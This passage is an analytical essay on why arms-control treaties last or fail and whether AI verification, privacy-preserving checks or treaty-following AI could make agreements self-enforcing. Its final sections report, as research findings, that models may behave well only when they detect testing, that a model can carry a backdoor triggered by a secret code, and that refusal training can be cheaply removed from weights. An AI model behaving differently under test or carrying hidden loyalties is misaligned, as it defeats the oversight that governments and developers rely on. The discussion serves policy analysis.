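Vaynman's work suggests that governments demand the closest inspection from partners they distrust, and that those treaties are often the ones most likely to fail anyway. This selection effect can distort comparisons between treaties. Suppose rivals sign 20 treaties with close inspection and friendlier states sign 20 with looser inspection. If fewer of the rivals' treaties survive after 30 years, inspection could look ineffective even if it helped those treaties last longer.

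| | With inspection | Without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties between rivals | 6 of 16 survive (38%) | 1 of 4 survives (25%) |
| Treaties between friendlier states | 4 of 4 survive (100%) | 12 of 16 survive (75%) |
| All treaties | 10 of 20 survive (50%) | 13 of 20 survive (65%) |

Inspection improves a treaty's chances in both groups, but the inspected treaties do worse overall because most of them are between rivals.

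The Uppsala scores fit this explanation. Miars and colleagues found that agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons. They attribute the highest scores mainly to politics, since Washington and Moscow had equal reasons to demand inspections of each other and equal ability to insist on them.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that whether an agreement had two parties or many was the best predictor of its type of inspection. The number of parties also affects how easily a treaty can end, since one exit ends a two-party treaty. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, adds that a state has good reason to leave a treaty with a rival that is breaking it. Leaving the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention because another state cheated, however, would usually achieve nothing.

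Some treaties ended without failing. START took effect in December 1994 with a fifteen-year term and expired on schedule in December 2009, after both sides had made the cuts it required. New START replaced it fourteen months later. The three low-scoring treaties have no expiry date, so they remain in force unless their members act to end them.

Timing also complicates the comparison. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Many of the closely inspected treaties therefore came from the same few years of unusually good relations. When those relations broke down, several treaties were in trouble at once, regardless of how they were inspected.

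One result from the same database is evidence against the idea that inspection drives states away. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied 128 agreements to see why some states sign but never ratify. The number of verification mechanisms had no statistically significant connection with the gap between signatures and ratifications, and agreements with more mechanisms had, if anything, a slightly smaller gap. But the data include only concluded agreements, so they miss any negotiations that failed because of demands for inspection, which Coe and Vaynman think happens often.

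### The Biological Weapons Convention

Long survival can hide a complete failure of compliance, as it did with the Biological Weapons Convention. It took effect in March 1975 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Members promise to consult each other about any doubts and can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

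The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme from the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the authorities blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it. In 1981 it also accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons made from fungi, known as "yellow rain", to communist forces in South-East Asia. Rodgers and Williams (2023), in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, consider it unlikely that yellow rain was Soviet biological warfare.

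Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to make up for its lack of inspection. Since 1986 they have been supposed to report each year on their biodefence laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but only 35 countries did so in 2003. The highest number in any year up to 2023 was 98 of 185 members, in 2022. After Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the ban, a group of government experts identified 21 measures that might help to verify it. Negotiators then spent years on an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001.

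It is hard to say how much inspectors would have found in the 1970s and 1980s. A factory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, and its owners can sterilise the equipment before visitors arrive. But the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. American and British experts who visited four of its institutes in January 1991 concluded that the work was offensive, despite their hosts' denials, though Pasechnik had already told them where to look.

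The Biological Weapons Convention survived because no member gained anything by leaving. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and did not want them back, so it could condemn the Soviet violation without changing its own plans. The Soviet Union could keep its weapons while remaining a member. Of the three measures of durability, the convention did very well at staying in legal force and very badly at keeping its most important member within its limits. The third, whether verification lasted, does not apply because the convention never had any.

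The Antarctic and Seabed treaties have lasted because few governments wanted to put weapons in those places. Pavel Podvig made a similar point to Rodgers and Williams about plutonium, saying that Washington and Moscow had kept to limits on producing it because neither needed any more.

### Does flexibility help?

Rodgers and Williams asked why some agreements are harder to reverse than others. They compared six that differed in membership, content and outcome. Four were the INF Treaty, New START, the Iran deal and the Biological Weapons Convention. In the fifth, President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev made parallel promises in 1991 to withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or verification. In the sixth, the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, enough in total for about 17,000 weapons.

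The researchers examined the political, legal and technical obstacles to going back on each agreement, and whether it endured. They concluded that flexible agreements were more resilient, usually because they had a withdrawal clause or an end date. Governments can adapt such agreements to new threats, and legislatures are more willing to approve them. In 1987, for example, Senator Sam Nunn urged Reagan to insist on a withdrawal clause in the INF Treaty.

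Rodgers and Williams's six cases support the argument about approval better than the one about resilience. Nearly all arms treaties have a withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why some last longer than others. The INF Treaty, which required both sides to destroy a whole class of missiles, lasted 31 years. The Iran deal was a political agreement that the Senate never had to ratify, and the United States left it within three years. New START had an end date, which let each side reconsider, and the treaty then expired. The 1991 promises are the best example of flexibility, since both sides kept them for decades, but the State Department now considers Russia's forces "inconsistent" with them. Rodgers and Williams describe the six cases as a first attempt.

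The argument that politics and management can matter more than technical safeguards is more convincing. Under the plutonium agreement, both countries planned to turn the material into reactor fuel, which would have made it very hard to use in weapons again. The American fuel plant ran far over budget, and in 2016 the Obama administration proposed to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that someone could later recover it, and suspended the agreement that year, citing American "inability and unwillingness" to carry it out. Everyone could see that the plant was unfinished, so inspectors had nothing to discover.

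### Conventional weapons in Europe

In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) applied a more formal method, qualitative comparative analysis, to 22 agreements made since the First World War. This method identifies combinations of conditions that go with success or failure, instead of estimating each condition's effect separately. Lippert recorded whether each agreement involved rival great powers, limited national forces, demilitarised an area, or delegated authority to an outside body. He then scored its success from 0 to 1, based on how long it lasted, whether the parties still carried it out, and whether and why they went to war.

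Agreements that limited the forces of rival great powers, with no demilitarised area and no outside body, tended to fail. Four fit this description:

| Agreement | Success score |
|---|---|
| London naval treaties, 1930 and 1936 | 0 |
| Anglo-German naval agreement, 1935 | 0 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 0.6 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | 0.4 |

Subtracting each score from 1 gives its degree of failure, and the average is 0.75. This average measures how consistently the combination goes with failure. The result is moderate, and half the cases behind it are naval agreements from the 1930s. It also includes the INF Treaty, even though Lippert rates it as more of a success than a failure.

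Agreements to demilitarise an area did better. Those on Svalbard, the Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits all scored 1 despite great-power rivalry and little or no delegation. But keeping soldiers off an island is easier than holding a rival's whole army at a fixed size, so these agreements may have required less of their members.

Three other agreements had exactly the same conditions but different results. The ceasefires in Kosovo and Georgia scored 1, the full mark, while the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine scored 0. Lippert suggests that Russia could accept the situation in Kosovo and Georgia but not the loss of influence in Ukraine. The score does not reflect why a ceasefire is stable. Lippert attributes the stability of Georgia's largely to Russia's control of the territory it wants.

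In his thesis on 37 agreements since 1918, Lippert found only a slight correlation between delegation and success, but a high one between the involvement of a third-party state and success. He did not test inspection. The INF Treaty scores 0 for delegation because the two sides inspected each other, although few treaties have had more inspectors on the ground. About half of the 37 agreements succeeded, and a third are still in effect. Many of the rest ended because relations had improved so much that they were no longer needed.

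### The causes side by side

The next table lists how the treaties ended and the main violations. The last column is a judgement about what might have happened, and "uncertain" marks entries where the evidence could support either answer.

| Case | Was cheating alleged? | Was it detected? | Stated reason for exit | Would better inspection have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar naval treaties | Suspected | Partly; the United States missed most Japanese violations | Japan demanded equal limits | Probably not |
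| SALT II limits, 1986 | Yes | Partly; some evidence was disputed | Soviet violations | Uncertain for ratification; probably not for the 1986 decision |
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | No | Nothing to detect | Missile threats from other states | No |
| North Korea and the NPT, 2003 | Yes | Yes, within months of the first inspection | American threats and IAEA bias | Probably not |
| Plutonium agreement, 2016 | No secret cheating | The delays were public | American failure to carry it out | No |
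| Iran deal, US exit in 2018 | Past weapons work | The IAEA reported that Iran was keeping the limits | Expiry dates, missiles, armed groups | Probably not |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | Yes | Yes, but it took about three years to understand the tests | Russian violation; Trump also cited China | Uncertain; only with much wider access |
| Open Skies, US exit in 2020 | Yes | Yes, Russia restricted flights openly | Russian restrictions and misuse of images | No |
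| Open Skies, Russian exit in 2021 | Feared leaks of images | No proof | US exit and no guarantees from the other members | No |
| New START, suspension in 2023 | Yes, by Washington | Yes, Russia refused inspections openly | American support for Ukraine | No |
| New START, expiry in 2026 | Yes | The refusal was open; a small excess of warheads was possible | Fixed term; Washington wanted a wider deal | Probably not |
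| Iraq and the NPT before 1991 | Little | Only after a war | No exit | Probably yes |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Yes, but wrongly by 2003 | Earlier concealment was | No exit; the United States invaded | Uncertain |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | Yes, by satellite | No exit | No |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | Fully only after a defection | No exit | Uncertain |
| Iran's secret enrichment before 2002 | Yes | After an exile group's announcement | No exit so far | Uncertain; earlier discovery was possible |
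| Syria's chemical weapons | Yes | The attacks were; much of the hidden stock was not | No exit | Uncertain for the stock; no for the attacks |
| Russia's use of chemical weapons | Yes | Largely | No exit | No |

Inspection seems to help more against hidden cheating than against open departure. In the first eleven rows of the table, a party left, suspended its duties or stopped observing the limits. Better inspection might have made a difference in only two of them, SALT II and the INF Treaty, and neither is a strong case. It looks more useful in the other seven, where the violator stayed in the treaty. Iraq before 1991 is the clearest example, because inspectors were already visiting the site where some of the secret work was going on.

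Like the list of safeguards violations, the table leaves out any government that inspection deterred from cheating. It also leaves out undiscovered violations.

### What a real test would need

A better study would follow each agreement year by year and estimate how inspection changed its chance of ending or being violated. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* used this kind of survival analysis on American international agreements and found that formal treaties outlasted executive agreements, which do not go through the Senate's approval procedure for treaties. In her study of ceasefires, Page Fortna showed how to deal with selection. She first examined conditions that made peace more or less likely before any agreement, such as a decisive victory or a history of earlier wars. She then checked whether the strongest ceasefires went to the hardest or the easiest cases, and still found that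 the content of an agreement mattered.

Some of the data needed to compare arms treaties already exists. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* covers agreements since 1817 and includes a dataset on verification mechanisms. Researchers would need to add how many inspections took place each year, how hostile the parties were before signing, how demanding the limits were, and when the military balance or the government changed. They would also need a list of failed negotiations. The hardest information to get would be when each violation occurred and when the other side learned of it, since governments keep much of this secret for decades.

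There may be too few treaties between great powers to draw firm statistical conclusions. The most useful cases would be those where inspections stopped for reasons unrelated to the parties' relations, which has happened at least twice. The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule, after which Russia probably began work on its secret missile. New START's inspections paused because of the pandemic, and the two governments extended the treaty during the pause.

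## Could AI verification make agreements enforce themselves?

Better inspection might have made a difference in at most two of the eleven cases in which a government left a treaty, suspended it or stopped observing its limits. Some people hope that AI could do much more than inspectors ever did. At its simplest, their argument has three steps:

1. AI will notice any violation almost at once, because it can read every satellite image, sensor and record.
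2. The other parties will punish a violation that they can see and prove.
3. A government that is sure of being caught and punished will not cheat, and a government that cannot gain by cheating has no reason to leave.

Verification alone would not make treaties enforce themselves, because governments often fail to punish violations they can see, as North Korea and Syria showed. A government can also leave a treaty without ever wanting to cheat. The United States wanted missile defences that the ABM Treaty banned, so it gave six months' notice and left.

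### Who makes the argument

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, comes close to this argument but does not fully accept it. In a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) expected AI treaties to be harder to check than nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so checking an AI treaty would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both. They thought early AI systems might help, because if these systems gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those countries could use them to enforce safety rules. The strongest countries would then be imposing the rules, whereas a self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps for its own benefit.

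On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman gave a better reason for optimism. If experiments showed that advanced AI systems would try to overthrow the governments that used them, each government would have a strong reason to slow down and would know that its rivals had the same reason. They could then add mutual transparency, with each keeping to the deal as long as it saw the others doing so. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, evidence of a shared danger increases the surplus from a deal, which better sensors cannot do. Shulman also said that such a deal might weaken once safety work had brought the apparent risk down to 1% or 0.1%, because people might treat it as zero and go ahead.

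A year later, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, host Rob Wiblin suggested to Shulman that new technology might bring "a very big increase in the ability of people to make agreements" and monitor one another, so countries could agree to slow down. Shulman replied that "you have to solve these coordination and cooperation problems", because each country would worry that another was going faster. He thought the great powers might manage it if they could limit their fear of a rival gaining a sudden military advantage.

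In the second part of the interview for 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed AI that several states develop together under a treaty. Each member would need to know that the AI kept to the agreed rules and did not secretly serve one of the others. He also said that a ban on automated armies would need a system in which "any attempt to break that arrangement is itself stopped". He did not predict that AI would provide such a system.

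In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose AI that refuses to breach a treaty. They call this a "powerful, verifiable and self-executing commitment mechanism", provided it proves technically and legally feasible. But a self-executing treaty is not necessarily self-enforcing. A machine can carry out the treaty's terms automatically, but the treaty enforces itself only if each government would rather leave the machine running than switch it off.

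These writers discuss different uses of AI in treaties. AI might detect more violations, let a country prove its compliance without exposing other secrets, or make a violation harder to commit.

### Detecting more

Satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis can reveal a lot without anyone entering a sensitive site. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, accepts this in *Proving the Negative* (2026), although he thinks the point is incomplete. Remote monitoring could replace some inspections. For example, a country could agree to open a missile silo while a satellite passed overhead, and software could compare the image with the country's declaration. START I already used a simple version of this idea by letting each side ask the other to display mobile missile launchers and bombers in the open.

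Software of this kind would have helped in some past cases. It could have searched every image of Siberia and perhaps found the Krasnoyarsk radar sooner. It might also have connected the 9M729 missile's flights from fixed and mobile launchers faster than American intelligence did. A host country can expel inspectors, as North Korea did, or unplug a camera on its own territory, but it cannot expel a satellite.

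But software cannot find what the sensor did not record, such as what the vehicles at Isfahan were carrying or how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

How much remote sensors can show depends on the technology. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe distinguish two ways dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, makes arms control harder. First, outsiders may be unable to tell military use from civilian use without closer access. Second, the technology may be deeply integrated into the rest of the economy or the armed forces, so closer access exposes more secrets. Daley illustrates this with two extremes that Vaynman and Volpe compare. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many unrelated commercial secrets.

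A large AI data centre has some features of both. It is hard to hide because it needs thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and special cooling. But the same chips can serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. A satellite can show a data centre's location and rough size, but not what it is computing.

The National Institute for Public Policy concludes that weapons-style limits do not suit AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons. It also expects that China, which is behind in several areas, would use an agreement to slow others down while it caught up. The first objection goes too far, because uranium also has civilian uses and the IAEA has counted it for decades. Chips are physical objects that inspectors could count in a similar way.

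Mauricio Baker reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which reviews how governments had verified non-proliferation treaties, US-Russian limits and nuclear test bans. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips would be about as hard as problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an incomplete early inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to. The IAEA's history supports starting early, because the agency already had inspectors and agreements in place when the discoveries in Iraq led governments to want wider access.

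The nuclear comparison is weaker for setting limits. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is today, but developers keep finding ways to get more capable AI from the same amount of computation. Daley points out that a training run below an agreed limit could therefore eventually produce a system the limit was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities by using more computation on each answer, with no new training run to detect. The parties would have to keep revising the limit, and they could disagree each time.

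AI may also make some violations harder to discover. Some of the best evidence of secret programmes has come from people inside them, such as Vladimir Pasechnik in the Soviet Union. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would be less likely to leak a violation to the press and would have no reason to fear prosecution. A programme that replaced scientists with AI agents would have fewer people who might defect.

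### Proving compliance without revealing other secrets

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspectors learn whether the other side is arming but nothing else of military use. Special hardware and cryptography might bring real inspections closer to that ideal.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe a scheme for rules on what data centres may compute. It has two main parts: narrow-purpose verification hardware inside the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. In outline, it could work like this:

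1. The new hardware records evidence of what the AI chips are doing.
2. The host sends this evidence, in a protected form, to the shared data centre.
3. Computers there compare it with the treaty's rules.
4. The other side learns whether the host complied, but does not see the evidence.

They deliberately assume that verification will be difficult. Developers can train a large model across many small data centres, and better algorithms quickly make the same chips more powerful. Armies and intelligence agencies also use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. Even so, they think governments could verify many agreements now and more after a few years of effort.

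| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

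The agreements that most resemble arms control are the hardest to verify, because AI-enabled weapons are mobile and armed forces do not want foreigners to examine their software.

Official efforts have produced mostly declarations. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, but it set no binding limits. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen in November 2026, but none of its four points was about AI.

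Checks that reveal less could have helped with several of the older treaties. Between the world wars, a check that showed only whether Britain was below an agreed ceiling would have kept its shortage of munitions secret. Similar checks might have let American agencies accept wider inspections under the INF Treaty.

Iran's fear of being bombed is harder to remove. Inspectors normally have to know where uranium is before they can check it, and its location is all an attacker needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention is another reason for caution. Its managed-access rules already protect a host's secrets, yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

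Daley also suspects that a yes-or-no answer would reveal more than it seems to. Many such answers over time could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if a rival combined the answers with satellite images and hiring records. The host would also have to worry about what future AI could extract from data it handed over today. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a government's intelligence services.

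Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government that worries about leaks provides less information, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic critics of the agreement then demand more access, which worsens the fear of leaks. Something similar happened in early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Technical evidence could inform the choice between three and seven, but each government had to decide how much risk to accept.

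### Blocking violations before they happen

Most arms control verification detects violations and leaves governments to respond, much as a speed camera records an offence so that someone can punish the driver later. Some proposals for AI would prevent violations, more like a car that will not start until the driver passes a breath test.

One is to put the limits into the chips. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss proposed hardware that could stop AI systems from having certain dangerous capabilities, though engineers may need several years to develop it. Another is treaty-following AI. A government's AI agents would obey its instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that before acting, an agent could:

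1. Look for possible treaty problems in its goal and its plan.
2. Find the relevant article and consider the plausible ways of reading it.
3. Consult other rules of international law, or the rulings of a tribunal, if the text is unclear.
4. Estimate how likely the action is to be a breach, and compare this with the level of legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
5. Refuse if the risk is too high, and otherwise continue.

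AI's legal skill is probably not the main obstacle to self-enforcing agreements. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a well-known international law contest. The judges gave them average to superior scores, some nearly perfect.

Treaty-following AI would restrain a government only in the work it gives to AI. Russian engineers could have designed the 9M729 without AI. But the more weapons research, logistics and targeting a government leaves to AI agents, the harder it would be to organise a violation they refused to help with.

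The table compares what each use of AI could do about four common causes of failure.

| Cause of failure | Better detection | Fewer exposed secrets | Built-in limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful exit | No help, because nothing is hidden | Removes one possible reason for leaving | Help only if the parties also restrict the right to leave |
| A shift in power | May give earlier warning | No help | Could hold the stronger side to the old terms |
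| Unwillingness to punish | Gives other governments better evidence | Little help | Nobody has to punish a violation that never happens |
| Revoked access | Satellites do not need permission | Removes one reason to refuse inspectors | Keep working until someone changes the system |

Limits built into weapons systems could do more than detection because many treaties broke down after governments knew the important facts. Governments often had no good answer to Iklé's question about what happens after detection, as in Syria. If AI controlled a country's aircraft and blocked the release of chemical weapons, nobody would have to vote on a punishment.

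Built-in limits could also help with the commitment problem that Fearon described, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain. In the earlier example, a device that held the rising state to 70% of the territory's value would remove its rival's reason to attack. But such devices would not have saved the INF Treaty from the American worry about China, because installing them in Russian and American systems would not have limited Chinese missiles.

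Patell and Guest examine an extreme case of this problem. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. A promise might fail because that power had changed what the United States could gain by breaking it, or because its leaders had changed their minds or been replaced by others who wanted different things. Arms treaties have run into both problems, as when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal.

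Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, putting something valuable in the hands of a third party. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike ordinary verification, this would penalize leaving the agreement as well as cheating on it. But AI might make the United States so rich that it no longer cared about losing the chips, or strong enough to take them back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything of this kind today.

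Lawful withdrawal is the hardest problem for AI that follows treaties. Nearly every arms treaty has a withdrawal clause, and a system that followed the ABM Treaty would have stopped enforcing its limits on 13 June 2002, when the US withdrawal took effect. Governments could write a treaty without such a clause, or require ten years' notice, but they could have done this without AI at any time in the past fifty years and rarely did.

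If both sides had used AI systems to follow New START, those systems would also have had to determine whether Russia's suspension of the treaty was legal. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could name a tribunal to settle such questions, but Washington and Moscow have never let an independent body judge their compliance with these treaties.

### Who controls the system

A government would be reluctant to put its army under software written by its rival. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that a company or a state could influence a model's legal judgments through its training or through hidden instructions. Models may also behave well only when they detect that they are being tested, and their written reasoning does not always match how they reached an answer. In one experiment, legal scholars found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international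 law but did not use it.

Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to rule out. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret code and then switch loyalties. He doubted that China or Russia could find every weakness hidden in a large American software product, and thought today's methods could not reliably rule out similar sabotage in AI. If both sides had all the training data, they could retrain the model and check that the result matched, but the country with the better AI might refuse to share its data. Even full access might not be enough, since people have managed to hide weaknesses in software whose code anyone can read.

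Shulman suggested a partial answer for the side with weaker AI. It could use its own models to question the stronger AI under strict rules that would make the truth easier to defend than a lie, such as making predictions in advance and recording experiments on video. He thought this might settle some critical questions, though the weaker side would still learn less than it could from a model it fully trusted. Governments also have a selfish reason to work on the problem. The US military, for example, should want to know that a contractor could not take control of its AI with a password.

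Even if both sides trusted the system at first, one of them could change it later. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse requests. Patell and Guest point out that a country would therefore have to prove that it had not altered its declared systems and that it had no secret ones. The IAEA faced the same two problems with uranium in Iraq.

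AI systems also help to build their successors. A lasting guarantee would require each generation to help build only systems with the same guarantee, and nobody knows how to ensure this. Such a guarantee could also be dangerous, because people need to be able to correct an AI system that has learned the wrong goals. If they keep that ability, they can use it to remove the treaty's limits. Nuclear weapons have electronic locks that stop an individual officer from using a weapon without permission, but the government keeps the codes.

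Built-in limits therefore still depend on someone noticing when a government replaces the system and punishing it for doing so. But if replacing the AI in an entire army took a year and other countries could see it happening, the limits would give them a year to respond. Patell and Guest add that a rival may not need a permanent guarantee, only one that lasts until it has caught up or the situation has changed in some other way.

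The biggest problem for an agreement on AI may be too little time to respond to a violation. Shulman and Armstrong warned that "a covert intelligence explosion could allow a treaty violator to withstand later sanctions". They meant a period when AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, so that a lead of a few months grows to many generations of technology. The Security Council took about fourteen years to impose sanctions on North Korea after inspectors found its plutonium discrepancy. In the numerical example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, detection can fail to deter a violator that arms fast enough, even when detection is certain. Daley makes a similar point about training runs. Discovering a banned run after the developer has finished and copied the model is too late, so the checks would have to work during training, and the parties would have to agree on their response beforehand.

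Aaron Scher's treaty proposal, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, combines verification with possible penalties. It would ban large-scale AI training, and violators could face penalties including sanctions and the destruction of their infrastructure. A credible threat to destroy data centres might deter cheating, but it would also give governments Iran's reason to fear inspectors, because a complete list of a country's data centres would also be a list of targets.

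The leading country might refuse to join at all. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." In Daley's view, the United States and China might agree to warn each other of large training runs as long as neither expects a small lead to last. If one of them expects a lead to bring lasting dominance, it has little to gain from warning its rival.
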